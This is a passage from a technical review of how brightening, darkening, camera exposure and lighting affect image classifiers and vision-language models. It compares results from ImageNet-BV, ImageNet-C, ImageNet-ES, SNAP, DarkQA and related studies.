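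A network's accuracy on the original photographs poorly predicts how much accuracy it loses when they are brightened. VGG19 ranks second on the originals but fifth at the highest brightness. Over the same range, GoogleNet loses 23 points, and its gap behind ResNet50 shrinks from ten points to less than one.

Five of the six networks do best on the unaltered photographs. GoogleNet scores 0.16 points higher at a factor of 0.9, a difference of about 80 images out of 50,000, which is too few to support any conclusion. DenseNet's accuracy does not fall steadily as the photographs get darker, since it is 0.02 points higher at 0.8 than at 0.9. Hu and colleagues write that every brightness change lowered the accuracy of every network, which is true except for GoogleNet's score at 0.9.

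### Why brightening costs more than darkening

Halving the pixel values lowers ResNet50's accuracy by 5.8 points, and doubling them lowers it by 14.1. Doubling also lowers accuracy more than halving does for the other networks. The drop is 1.7 times as large for AlexNet and about four times as large for DenseNet.

The asymmetry between brightening and darkening mostly disappears when the factor is changed by equal steps instead of equal ratios. ResNet50 loses 5.8 points at 0.5 and 5.2 at 1.5, and AlexNet also loses more at 0.5. Equal ratios are the better comparison for light, because halving or doubling the encoded values corresponds to dividing or multiplying the light by 4.6.

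Clipping probably explains most of the difference. Doubling the stored values turns every value of 128 or more into 255, and multiplying by 2.9 does the same to every value of 88 or more. The average red value in ImageNet is about 124, so doubling brings it close to the limit and multiplying by 2.9 takes it far past. Halving merges only adjacent values and leaves 128 distinct levels.

Clipping also distorts colour, because each channel reaches the limit of 255 separately. An orange pixel with red 200, green 120 and blue 40 becomes 255, 240 and 80 when doubled, which is yellow. Multiplying the original values by 2.9 gives 255, 255 and 116, a paler yellow. Halving them gives 100, 60 and 20, a darker version of the same orange.

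Since halving clips nothing, the losses at a factor of 0.5 must come almost entirely from the constants inside the networks and the subtraction of an average colour. These losses range from 3.2 points for DenseNet to 13.3 for AlexNet. When photographs are brightened, the constants and clipping both contribute to the loss, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. One way to separate them would be to run a network without such constants on the same files, since any loss would then have to come from clipping.

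The sweep also covers a much narrower range of darkening than of brightening. It stops at a factor of 0.5, where most networks have lost only a few points of accuracy. The ResNet-50 that Geng and colleagues tested lost more than 50 points at 0.05, so severe darkening can do as much harm as anything in the table. Hu and colleagues report a positive correlation between brightness and loss of accuracy, but this applies only above the original brightness. Below it, accuracy falls as the image gets darker.

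### Did the networks train on the test photographs?

The accuracies in ImageNet-BV on the unaltered photographs are higher than they should be. The clean error rates in the ImageNet-C paper by Hendrycks and Dietterich correspond to validation accuracies of 56.5% for AlexNet, 72.4% for VGG-19 and 76.1% for ResNet-50. The ImageNet-BV figures are higher by 15, 10 and nearly 10 points. Its DenseNet score is 7.8 points above DenseNet-121's and 5 points above the larger DenseNet-161's. With 50,000 images, chance would change an accuracy by only about 0.2 points.

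A likely explanation is that the photographs come from ImageNet's training set. Hu and colleagues write that they selected 50 images at random from each class, but they don't say which part of ImageNet they used. The validation set has exactly 50 images per class, so they would have had to use every image. The training set has more than a thousand per class on average. Better training recipes could explain part of the excess for the newer networks, but they are unlikely to add 15 points to AlexNet's accuracy.

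If this is right, the accuracies in the table are too high for new photographs, and the size of the losses is uncertain as well. A network may recognise a photograph it was trained on partly from details that it would never use on an unfamiliar one. Strong brightening could destroy those details, which would make the measured loss larger than the loss on new photographs. The measured loss could also be too small, since a network might still classify a familiar photograph correctly at a brightness where it would misclassify a new one.

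Four networks have a published figure to compare. Ranked from most to least excess accuracy, they are AlexNet, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet, and they rank the same by accuracy lost, both at half brightness and at 2.9 times the original brightness. This is weak evidence that lost familiarity inflates the losses, because there are only four networks and AlexNet might have done worst anyway.

Comparisons between brightness levels should be more reliable than the absolute accuracies, because each network is tested on the same photographs at every level. On new photographs, accuracy would probably still change little near the original brightness and fall steeply beyond a factor of 1.5, but a ResNet50's accuracy at double brightness would probably differ from 72%.

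### Three modified versions of ResNet50

Hu and colleagues also tested a ResNet-RS-50, an NF-ResNet50 and a ResNet50 trained with AugMix. ResNet-RS is a family of ResNets with improved training and scaling. NF stands for "normaliser-free", meaning that the network has no batch normalisation. Training instead limits the size of the adjustments to the network's weights.

All three did better than the ordinary ResNet50 on the altered photographs, but they still became less accurate as the photographs were made brighter or darker than the originals. The AugMix network was more accurate than ResNet-RS-50 up to a brightness factor of 1.4 and less accurate above that. The paper plots these comparisons as curves without giving the accuracies, so the size of the gains is unclear.

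Hu and colleagues conclude that the three networks are more robust to brightness. Higher accuracy on brightened photographs doesn't establish this, because a network that is more accurate on all photographs will also be more accurate on bright ones. The relevant measure is how many points of accuracy each network loses when the photographs are brightened. The researchers also probably tested the networks on training images, and a longer or stronger training process may have fitted those images more closely.

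NF-ResNet50, which has no batch normalisation, also lost accuracy when images were darkened. This suggests that batch normalisation with fixed statistics is not the only cause of sensitivity to brightness. The drop is what one would expect if bias terms and the subtraction of an average colour are enough to cause errors.

### Brightness in ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C from ImageNet's validation set, so classifiers trained on the training set haven't seen its photographs. They say only that its brightness corruption imitates changes in the strength of daylight. Their paper doesn't give the formula, which is in the public code, or state whether the five severities brighten the image, darken it or do both.

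ImageNet-P, a companion dataset to ImageNet-C, turns each photograph into a short video in which one property changes a little from frame to frame. *AUGMIX* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) describes the brightness videos as getting progressively brighter. If the brightness severities in ImageNet-C work the same way, a good score on them would not show that a network can handle dim images.

Corruption error doesn't show how mild the brightness corruption is. ResNet-50's scores for brightness and contrast were converted into ordinary error rates earlier, and the table adds the rates for other kinds of damage.

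| Corruption | Corruption error | AlexNet's error | ResNet-50's error | Increase over undamaged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 57% | 56.5% | 32% | 8 points |
| JPEG compression | 77% | 60.7% | 47% | 23 points |
| Fog | 66% | 81.9% | 54% | 30 points |
| Contrast | 71% | 85.3% | 61% | 37 points |
| Motion blur | 78% | 78.6% | 61% | 37 points |
| Defocus blur | 75% | 82.0% | 62% | 38 points |
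| Gaussian noise | 80% | 88.6% | 71% | 47 points |
| Shot noise | 82% | 89.4% | 73% | 49 points |

Brightness is the least harmful of the 15 corruptions for both ResNet-50 and AlexNet. The 8 points may slightly overestimate the harm from brightness, because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved every altered image as a lightly compressed JPEG, and the compression adds some damage.

The ranking partly reflects how strong the designers made each corruption. No common scale equates an amount of brightening with an amount of blur, and stronger brightness levels would have moved brightness up the ranking. In ImageNet-BV, for example, ResNet50 loses about 8 points of accuracy at a brightness factor of 1.7 and almost four times as many at 2.9.

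A photograph taken in poor light usually suffers from several of these corruptions at once. Hendrycks and Dietterich link Gaussian noise to low light, and contrast to lighting conditions. ImageNet-C applies each corruption separately, so its brightness score excludes the effects of noise, blur and loss of contrast. Adding up the accuracy losses from each corruption would not give the loss from a dim room either, because the corruptions may interact.

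Brightness is also where newer networks improved most on AlexNet. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, ResNet-50's error rises slightly more than AlexNet's when the images are corrupted (a relative corruption error of 105%), so Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness itself had barely changed. For brightness alone the figure is 62%, the lowest of the 15. Adding batch normalisation to VGG-19 lowered the brightness figure from 82% to 68%, even though batch normalisation's fixed statistics can mislead a network when the brightness changes.

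### How far one score can be trusted

Three groups tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on the brightness images and got different error rates, although their networks had almost the same accuracy on undamaged images (76.1% to 76.2%). The network that Yin and colleagues trained had an error rate of 30%. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported a corruption error that converts to an error rate of 32%. Hendrycks and colleagues reported a corruption error of 65%, which converts to an error rate of 37%.

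The differences between groups' results may come from the training runs or from how each group prepared its images, so a gap of a few points between two methods means little unless one group trained and tested both. For example, in experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, AugMix lowered the corruption error on brightness from 65% to 58%, which corresponds to a drop from 37% to 33% in ordinary error. They had left brightness and contrast edits out of the training, so the network had not trained on the changes used in the test. But Hendrycks and Dietterich measured about 33% for a ResNet-50 without AugMix.

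Part of the gain on brightened images reflects a general improvement in accuracy. AugMix also lowered the error rate on unaltered images, from 23.9% to 22.4%, so the increase in error due to brightness shrank by only about 2.5 points, from roughly 13 to 10. The error rate on images with altered contrast fell much more, from 67% to 49%.

ImageNet-P measures how often a classifier's top class changes from one frame of a video to the next. In the brightness videos the steps are tiny, yet AlexNet's prediction changes at 4.9% of them and that of the ResNet-50 tested by Hendrycks and Dietterich changes at about 3%. A video has more than 30 frames, so ResNet-50's prediction changes about once per video on average. In videos that slowly rescale the picture, it changes at about 11% of the steps. AugMix reduced the rate on brightness videos from about 3.2% to 2.2% in experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues.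 These rates also count changes from one wrong class to another, so they can't be converted into accuracy.

### Where the loss sets in

A classifier in a camera system may encounter small changes all day and severe ones only occasionally, so it matters how large a change must be before accuracy falls. Paul, Drolia and colleagues (2021) varied the brightness of ImageNet pictures in *AQuA*, a study of video analysis at NEC Laboratories America, using an index where 1 is the original brightness. Their classifier, a ResNet101, was 90% accurate on the original pictures. Both brightening and darkening reduced its accuracy, with a steep drop above an index of 1.25. Motion blur and defocus blur reduced accuracy almost linearly, starting with the smallest amounts. Four other classifiers behaved similarly.

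Paul and colleagues do not specify whether the 90% is top-1 or top-5 accuracy (the share of images with the correct class among the model's first five choices), so the figure is hard to compare with other results. The sharp bend at 1.25 may also depend on the spacing of their test levels. ImageNet-BV uses finer steps, and ResNet50's accuracy loss per step of 0.1 grows there without a clear threshold, from about half a point just above the original brightness to nearly two points at a factor of 2, and then stays near two.

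Top-1 accuracy registers no harm until the top class changes. Paul and colleagues therefore defined a more sensitive measure, the classifier opinion score:

$$\Big(c+\frac{N-r}{N}\Big)_{\text{original}}-\Big(c+\frac{N-r}{N}\Big)_{\text{distorted}}$$

Here $c$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, $r$ is the rank of that class among all $N$ classes, and the score is an average over several classifiers. If brightening lowers $c$ from 0.8 to 0.5 and the correct class stays first, the score is 0.3, although top-1 accuracy has not changed. On this measure, a picture can be closer to being misclassified even after a brightness change small enough that the accuracy curve is still flat.

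AQuA is a small network trained to predict the score from a picture alone, so that a camera can discard bad frames before the main analysis. In a face recognition test with random distortions of several kinds, it removed 17.6% of the false matches and 0.55% of the correct ones. A standard measure of how good a picture looks to people removed 6.1% of the false matches, so how a picture looks to a person is a weak guide to whether software will misread it.

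AQuA was also tested on two confidential customer videos with real lighting problems instead of software edits. In one, the sun shone straight into the camera and washed out parts of the picture. The other, filmed after sunset, was noisy and underexposed. AQuA classified fewer frames as bad in the night video than in the sunlit one. This is consistent with the ImageNet experiments, in which overexposure did more harm than underexposure, although two videos are little evidence.

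Easy tasks can tolerate larger changes. Nilsson, Jakobsen and Alonso-Fernandez (2020), in *Detection and Classification of Industrial Signal Lights for Factory Floors*, trained a modified AlexNet to read the coloured lamps that show whether a machine is running. The network chose between ten classes, such as "green" or "yellow and red", and reached over 99% on ordinary test images. They then altered the brightness by gamma correction, which raises each pixel value $v$, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power:

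$$v'=v^{\gamma}$$

A power $\gamma$ below 1 brightens the picture, and a power above 1 darkens it. Black and white don't change, so no values are clipped, and the middle tones change most. For example, a value of 0.25 becomes 0.5 with $\gamma=0.5$ and 0.125 with $\gamma=1.5$. With the strongest settings, $\gamma=0.25$ and $\gamma=2.5$, the same value becomes 0.71 and 0.03.

On the largest images, 20 by 45 pixels, accuracy stayed close to 99% at the two moderate settings. Moderate defocus blur lowered it to about 84% and severe blur to about 52%. At the two extreme settings, accuracy fell very quickly even on these images. Rounding may explain part of this drop at $\gamma=2.5$, because pixel values of 21 and below all become 0 in an 8-bit file.

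Brightness changes reduced accuracy more when the lamps were small in the image. For lamps of 7 by 13 pixels, accuracy was about 97% with no change in brightness and stayed above 90% with moderate changes. For lamps of 6 by 11 pixels, it stayed above 75%.

These high scores come from video of a single scene in one factory hall, and a lit lamp is bright against its housing whatever happens to the rest of the picture. Nilsson and colleagues acknowledge that the system would need more varied video to work elsewhere.

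### Scores for newer models

The brightness scores given so far are for networks designed between 2012 and 2021. They may not apply to models trained on data from the web. Li and colleagues argue that most of ImageNet-C is now familiar to those models.

Researchers still use ImageNet-C with newer models, though often for other purposes. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) applies it to three vision transformers, DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP, to study methods that remove a feature, such as a watermark or a kind of image damage, from a model's internal representation of a picture. It uses ten classes and the most harmful corruptions. Its main results on ImageNet-C concern shot noise and glass blur, which were also among the worst for ResNet-50, with error rates of 73% and 74%. The *SWORDBENCH* results measure how well the removal works, so they can't be compared with ResNet-50's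 error of 32% on brightness.

More recent evidence on darkness comes from vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and produce a written answer. A classifier picks from a fixed list, but these models can also guess using general knowledge from their training. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence that the model detected the object in the picture.

### Darkened pixels compared with missing photons

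Park, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *DarkQA*, compared the effect of darker pixels with that of a noisier signal. They took 3,911 views from 3D scans of 52 indoor scenes and used fixed rules to generate about 9,400 questions about them. The questions ask what type of room is shown, whether it suits a purpose such as sleeping, whether a certain object is present, what colour something is and which object is closest. The model chooses from a short list of answers, and random guessing would score 33.35%.

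Every view has five dark versions. Photographers measure exposure in stops, each of which halves the light, and the five levels reduce it by 2, 4, 6, 7.5 and 9 stops. For the noise-free versions, Park and colleagues undo the encoding of a pixel value $x$, reduce the light by $\Delta$ stops and encode the result again:

$$x'=\big(2^{-\Delta}\,x^{2.2}\big)^{1/2.2}=2^{-\Delta/2.2}\,x$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary brightness factor, which allows a comparison with the other experiments.

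| Level | Stops | Remaining light | Brightness factor | Stored value of a white pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 0.53 | 136 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/16 | 0.28 | 72 |
| 3 | 6 | 1/64 | 0.15 | 39 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 1/181 | 0.09 | 24 |
| 5 | 9 | 1/512 | 0.06 | 15 |

The mildest level is close to the darkest level in ImageNet-BV. The most severe level leaves an 8-bit file with only 16 values from black to white.

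A second set of versions has the same reductions in exposure plus simulated camera noise. Park and colleagues convert each picture back into an estimate of the raw sensor reading and add shot noise, read noise, banding across rows and rounding error. To simulate the shot noise, they divide the signal by a number between 100 and 300, draw random photon counts and amplify the signal again. They then process the noisy reading into an ordinary picture and darken it.

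The simulation was checked against real pairs of normal and dark photographs from an indoor camera. Adding noise brought the simulated pictures slightly closer to the real ones overall and brought their noise pattern much closer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match, fell from 14.8 with darkening alone to 3.3 with added noise.

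Darkening alone lowered the accuracy of the vision-language models, and adding noise at the same exposure lowered it further. This simulated comparison at equal brightness, which the theory requires, supports the claim that multiplying pixel values underestimates how much real darkness reduces accuracy.

The size of the underestimate at each level is less certain. Park and colleagues call the noise level-dependent, but the procedure they describe draws the amplification from the same range at all five levels. Dividing the signal by 100 to 300 is a loss of about 7 to 8 stops. That suits the darkest levels, but a real camera would normally produce much less noise at the mildest level, where the picture looks only 2 stops darker.

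At the two darkest levels, accuracies of 30% to 35% are about what guessing would achieve. At the darkest level, some models did worse than GPT-4 did without the picture, when it had only the question and its knowledge of what homes usually contain.

Park and colleagues examined the errors of one model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, at the darkest level. It answered "black" to 87.7% of the colour questions, though black was correct for only 15.0%. It answered "living room" to 67.0% of the room questions, though that was correct for only 32.4%. When asked whether an object was present, it missed 89.4% of the objects that were there and wrongly reported 5.0% of those that were not. This preference for a few answers resembles what the theory of bias terms predicts for classifiers. But "black" is also a reasonable description of the pixels, so the model may have been naming the colours as they appeared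 in the darkened picture.

Using software to brighten dark pictures before the model receives them raised accuracy at the two darkest levels but lowered it at the three milder ones. A system that brightened every dim picture would therefore sometimes reduce accuracy.

In a further test, people and GPT-4o, then a leading vision-language model, gave free-text answers to open questions about the homes. GPT-4o scored 75.0% in normal light, 72.4% at 4 stops and 66.8% at 7.5 stops. The human score fell from 85.1% to 74.2% and then to 50.7%. A white pixel at 7.5 stops makes a screen emit roughly half a percent of its maximum light, so people looking at an ordinary display may be unable to distinguish shades that the model receives as different numbers. The results therefore don't show that the model would outperform a person in a dark room.

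## Accuracy on photographs taken under controlled light and exposure

Researchers can vary the light by photographing the same objects or pictures repeatedly in a room where they control the lamps and camera settings. The labels stay the same, as they do when software edits an existing photograph, but the noise, blur and clipping arise in a real camera.

### Toys under six lightings

Small NORB, an early dataset of this kind, contains photographs of toys from five broad categories under six lighting conditions. Babaiee, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification*, trained networks on one lighting condition, which they call Light0, and tested them on all six. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over six training runs. Random guessing would score about 20%.

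| Network | Light0 (training) | Light1 | Light2 | Light3 | Light4 | Light5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 88.4 | 82.2 | 46.4 | 86.2 | 58.8 | 79.5 |
| With batch normalisation | 89.2 | 84.0 | 37.4 | 87.3 | 56.2 | 78.9 |
| One centre-surround filter | 91.0 | 90.6 | 62.5 | 87.3 | 61.8 | 81.6 |
| Two centre-surround filters | 93.3 | 90.9 | 56.7 | 91.2 | 61.9 | 88.2 |

The plain network lost 2 points of accuracy under Light3 and 42 under Light2, so the effect of a new lighting can range from almost nothing to halving the accuracy. The results identify the lightings only by number, so they don't show whether Light2 is dim or comes from an unusual direction. Batch normalisation with fixed statistics lowered accuracy under Light2 even further, although its score there also varied most between runs.

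The last two networks contain filters modelled on cells in the retina, which compare a small central area with the ring around it. In the two-filter network, the weight of a pixel at distance $d$ from the filter's centre is

$$w(d)=h_1\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d^2}{2(\gamma\sigma)^2}\Big)-h_2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ sets the width of the filter and $\gamma$, which is below 1, is the ratio of the centre's radius to the surround's. Babaiee and colleagues choose the constants $h_1$ and $h_2$ so that the positive weights add up to 1 and the negative ones to −1. On an evenly lit plain surface the filter therefore gives 0, however bright the surface is.

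The filter subtracts the brightness of the surround from that of the centre, so its output doesn't change when the same number is added to every pixel, but does change when every pixel is multiplied. A centre of 100 in a surround of 80 gives 20, and at half brightness it gives 10. A second filter with opposite signs responds to dark spots in bright surroundings. The network adds the two filters' outputs to those of two separate groups of ordinary learned filters. The learned filters still receive the raw brightness, and the design doesn't remove the network's bias terms.

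The two-filter network was more accurate than the plain one under every lighting, but much of its advantage was higher accuracy in general, since it was already 4.9 points ahead under the training light. It lost an average of 15.5 points under the five new lightings, compared with 17.8 for the plain network, and under Light4 it lost slightly more than the plain network did. Its advantage was much larger on noisy images. When Babaiee and colleagues added strong Gaussian noise to the Light0 test images, accuracy fell to 26.5% for the plain network and 70.4% for the two-filter network. In a dark room, this advantage on noisy images may matter more than the advantage under new lamps.

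These networks were trained on images taken under a single lighting condition. ImageNet networks are trained on photographs taken under thousands of different conditions, so the NORB losses are probably near the upper end of the accuracy loss that a change of lamps can cause on well-exposed photographs.

### A glowing picture in a dark room

Baek and colleagues built the ImageNet-ES dataset by photographing pictures on a screen, to avoid the time it would take to photograph thousands of real objects under every combination of lamp and camera setting. They put a large television in a completely dark room and showed 2,000 photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes. They used half of the photographs for testing, and photographed each of these 1,000 with two ceiling lamps on and again with them off. Under each lighting condition, they took five shots with auto exposure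 and 27 with manual settings, which combined three ISO values (250, 2,000 and 16,000), three shutter speeds (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1000 of a second) and three apertures (f/5, f/9 and f/16).

These 27 settings span a factor of about 160,000 in brightness, or 17 stops. The highest ISO amplifies the signal 64 times as much as the lowest, the slowest shutter admits 250 times as much light as the fastest, and the widest aperture admits about ten times as much as the narrowest. No scene can look normal at both ends of that range, so the average over all 27 settings depends heavily on which settings the designers chose.

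ResNet-50 classified 86.3% of the original photographs correctly. On the photographs of the screen, its accuracy was 32.2% under auto exposure, 50.2% on average across the manual settings and 80.1% at the best manual setting. DINOv2-g, a vision transformer with 1.1 billion parameters, scored 94.7% on the originals, 84.3% under auto exposure, 79.6% on average across the manual settings and 94.2% at the best manual setting.

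The accuracy lost at the best setting is an upper limit on the harm done by rephotographing a screen, because those photographs also went through the screen, the lens and the cropping. ResNet-50 lost only 6.2 points at that setting. It lost another 47.9 points with auto exposure, which must come from the exposures the camera set, unless the screen itself photographs worse at those exposures. For DINOv2-g, the two losses are 0.5 and 9.9 points.

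In this experiment, switching the lamps on or off affected accuracy far less than changing the camera's exposure. Under auto exposure, switching the lamps changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points, depending on the model. With the camera fixed at one manual setting, the largest change was 18.2 points. By comparison, with the lamps on, ResNet-50 scored 79.0% at the best camera settings and 4.5% at the worst.

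The design makes that result likely, because a screen produces its own light and turning off the lamps removes only the light that the glass reflects. The experiment provides a good deal of evidence about exposure errors and luminous objects such as traffic lights, but little about how well classifiers recognize a chair or a dog in a dim room.

### Printed pictures under six lightings

Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, replaced the screen with prints, which depend on the lamps as ordinary objects do. They printed the same 1,000 test pictures on A4 sheets of PVC and photographed them under six lightings that differed in strength and direction. They left out the setting with both lamps off because the prints came out black. The camera settings were the same as before, and the result is a dataset of 192,000 photographs called ImageNet-ES Diverse.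 (Researchers have also used both datasets to test shift detectors, retraining and camera control.)

Accuracy was much lower on the prints than on the screen. Under auto exposure, ResNet-50 scored 17.6% on the prints and DINOv2-g scored 62.8%. Averaged over twelve models, accuracy was 34.2% on the prints and 59.8% on the screen.

One reason for the lower accuracy on prints is that a print reflects only part of the lamplight, so the same camera settings record less light than they do from a screen. Baek and colleagues show examples in which a shutter speed of 1/1000 of a second suits a glowing screen but leaves a print almost black. ResNet-50's accuracy on the prints averaged only 12.0% over the 27 manual settings. Auto exposure can make up for the missing light, but doing so adds noise or blur. Prints also have less contrast, since black ink reflects some light while a black pixel on the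 OLED screen emits none.

Poor exposure can't explain the whole loss, however. Baek and colleagues also calculated accuracy by counting a picture as correct if ResNet-50 correctly classified any of its 27 photographs, one at each camera setting. On this generous count, ResNet-50 scored 92.4% on the screen, above its 86.0% on the originals, but only 63.1% on the prints. Its accuracy on the prints was therefore at least 22.9 points lower than on the originals at every setting tested.

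### The size of the print

Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, tested whether the printing and framing could be responsible. They reprinted 20 of the 1,000 pictures at two sizes and photographed each size with the lens zoomed out and zoomed in. They used the same 27 manual settings and a single studio lamp at five strengths from 1% to 100%.

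The published description of ImageNet-ES Diverse doesn't fully specify the size of the printed pictures. In their reconstruction, Yuan and colleagues printed one image pixel per dot at 600 dots per inch, so a picture 500 pixels wide is only about 2 centimetres across. Their large prints were 13 centimetres wide. The table gives accuracy averaged over twelve model configurations.

| Photographs of the same 20 pictures | Auto exposure | Average of manual settings |
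|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES Diverse, as released | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Small print, wide view | 53.9% | 31.2% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 37.4% |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3% | 56.4% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 58.9% |

Enlarging the print raised accuracy under auto exposure by 27 to 32 points under the same lighting. With 20 pictures, each picture counts for 5 points, so differences of a few points mean little, but this increase is too large to dismiss.

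The small print with a wide view follows the published design most closely, but it still scored 25 points above the released photographs, which look darker and blurrier than the new ones. Yuan and colleagues used a different camera, different lamps and manual instead of automatic focus. Their results don't separate the effects of these changes, so the cause of the remaining gap is unknown, and ResNet-50's score of 17.6% doesn't measure how much lighting harms a classifier.

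The large prints give a better idea of that harm. Accuracy on them was 86% to 88%, averaged over all five lamp strengths, including the 1% setting. The twelve models in Baek and colleagues' study averaged 90.7% on the originals of all 1,000 pictures. The two figures come from different sets of pictures, but they suggest that a large change in the strength of the light lowers accuracy by only a few percentage points when auto exposure can compensate for it. The pictures didn't move and the camera stood on a tripod, so a slow shutter didn't blur them, though it would have blurred a person walking through the room.

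### Model size and pretraining

Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute scores, because every model received the same photographs. In the table below, the figures for the originals and the screen come from the first ImageNet-ES study, and those for the prints come from the second. EfficientNet is a family of small convolutional networks, and SwinV2 is a family of vision transformers. OpenCLIP was trained to match two billion web pictures with their captions, and DINOv2 was trained without labels on a curated collection of 142 million pictures.

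| Model | Parameters | Originals | Screen, auto exposure | Screen, best setting | Prints, auto exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 86.3% | 32.2% | 80.1% | 17.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 60 million | 87.6% | 41.1% | 83.3% | 21.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5 million | 88.1% | 51.4% | 83.8% | 21.8% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 12 million | 88.3% | 62.0% | 86.8% | 33.6% |
| SwinV2-B | 88 million | 92.0% | 60.1% | 89.0% | 30.8% |
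| OpenCLIP-b | 87 million | 94.3% | 66.3% | 92.7% | 38.8% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 632 million | 94.7% | 79.1% | 94.7% | 45.5% |
| DINOv2-b | 90 million | 93.6% | 74.5% | 92.2% | 44.5% |
| DINOv2-g | 1.1 billion | 94.7% | 84.3% | 94.2% | 62.8% |

Within each family, the larger model was more accurate in every column. Its advantage over the smaller model was 9 to 13 points on the screen under auto exposure, but about 1 point or less on the originals. Testing only on ordinary photographs would therefore miss most of the difference between a small and a large model of the same type.

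Model size doesn't explain the differences between families. EfficientNet-B0 has a twelfth as many parameters as ResNet-152 and about the same accuracy on the original images, but it scored 10 points higher on photographs of the screen taken with auto exposure. EfficientNet-B3 also beat SwinV2-B, which is seven times as large. Developers trained all four models only on ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes, so the difference must come from the models' designs or training methods.

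Three models in the table are similar in size, with 87 to 90 million parameters, so comparing them gives a rough test of pretraining. On the screen under auto exposure, SwinV2-B, trained on ImageNet alone, scored 60.1%, OpenCLIP-b scored 66.3% and DINOv2-b scored 74.5%. Training on more varied pictures probably helps, but the number of pictures can't be the only factor, because OpenCLIP-b scored lower than DINOv2-b despite having a training collection about fourteen times as large. The three models also differ in how they were trained, so the comparison doesn't show that the pictures alone caused the gains.

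Web-scale pretraining didn't always help. In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP, the model on which OpenCLIP is based, by having it match each photograph to a written class name without further training. It scored 87.6% on the originals, 49.0% on the screen under auto exposure and 37.7% on the prints. It did slightly worse than EfficientNet-B0 on the screen but 16 percentage points better on the prints. A ranking of models on one of these datasets may therefore not hold on the other, even though both start from the same pictures.

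### Real objects

For *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) photographed real objects rather than pictures of objects. They arranged 100 scenes on a table covered in grey cloth, each with two to five objects from one of ten classes, such as cups, ties or keyboards. Two LED panels lit the table at 1,000 lux, roughly an overcast day, or at 10 lux, roughly twilight. They photographed each scene at combinations of 18 shutter speeds, seven ISO values and five apertures, then discarded photographs that were more than 95% black or white, which left 37,558.

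The photographs were sorted by how many stops each was from the best exposure, defined as the one closest to the camera's automatic choice. All 23 classifiers did best within two stops of it, a range that corresponds to brightness factors from about 0.5 to 1.9. Within that range, eight of the ten best models matched or exceeded their accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy fell on both sides of the range, and it fell further on underexposed photographs than on overexposed ones.

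This is the opposite of the result with software edits, where doubling the pixel values did more harm than halving them. Noise, which software darkening leaves out, probably accounts for part of the difference. The tone curves in cameras may also compress bright areas gradually, so real overexposure clips less than multiplying pixel values does. The objects differ too, and dark keyboards and remote controls may remain recognisable in a photograph that is far too bright.

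Larger models trained on more pictures again did better. Every model that scored above 80% over the whole dataset had at least 200 million parameters and was trained on at least 400 million images. Only two models, both versions of CLIP, came close to their ImageNet accuracy on average. Part of the other models' drop in accuracy is unrelated to light, because most of ImageNet's photographs date from before 2009 and models trained on them often failed to recognise modern mobile phones. The change in accuracy between exposures is therefore a better measure of the effect of lighting than the overall score.

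Kotseruba and Tsotsos also report that small changes in camera settings can change a model's answer. Different combinations of shutter speed, ISO and aperture can produce nearly identical photographs, so they grouped those with the same exposure and scene. For each group they divided the standard deviation of the results by their mean, and they counted the groups in which this ratio was above 1. If each result is simply right or wrong and a share $p$ is right, the ratio is

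$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},$$

which exceeds 1 only when $p$ is below one half. The measure then counts groups in which the model is sometimes right but usually wrong, and misses those in which it is usually right but sometimes fails. A model with low accuracy can therefore look more sensitive to camera settings than it is.

### Photographs that suit people and photographs that suit models

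Baek and colleagues conclude from both of their datasets that the photographs models classify most accurately are not those that look best to people. In ImageNet-ES, some photographs taken at the best settings for models were so light that a person could hardly tell what they showed, while some taken at the worst settings were easier to read. In the print dataset, a ResNet-50 tested under three of the lightings scored 64% to 67% on photographs that looked too dark or too bright to people, but 20% to 49% on those taken with auto exposure or a setting that suits human viewers. They argue that cameras should choose exposures to suit the model rather than human viewers.

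The low scores under auto exposure are real, but they probably don't occur because auto exposure in general produces pictures that networks can't read. Kotseruba and Tsotsos examined the camera settings stored with the images in 13 common datasets and found that 50% to 80% of the photographs were taken in an automatic mode. Only about 3% of the images had complete records, so the figure may not represent the rest. Still, most classifiers have probably learned largely from automatically exposed photographs, and they do very well on new ones from the same sources. ResNet-50, for example, scores 86% on the originals.

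The other experiments also suggest that the problem was the set-up rather than auto exposure itself. For the real objects in SNAP, accuracy was highest near the camera's automatic exposure. In all four of Yuan and colleagues' print set-ups, accuracy was 0.6 to 1.6 points higher with auto exposure than with the exposure that made the model most confident for each picture. Auto exposure probably set the exposure badly for the screen and the original prints, but the reasons are not clear from either dataset.

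The comparison with people also rests on examples, without a count of how many of these photographs people could name. Kotseruba and Tsotsos did test people, showing 43 volunteers a total of 8,600 SNAP photographs for a fifth of a second each and asking what the objects were or how many there were. The vision-language models they tested on the same kinds of question did not reach human accuracy, even on well-exposed photographs.

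### Flat targets, and light from the side

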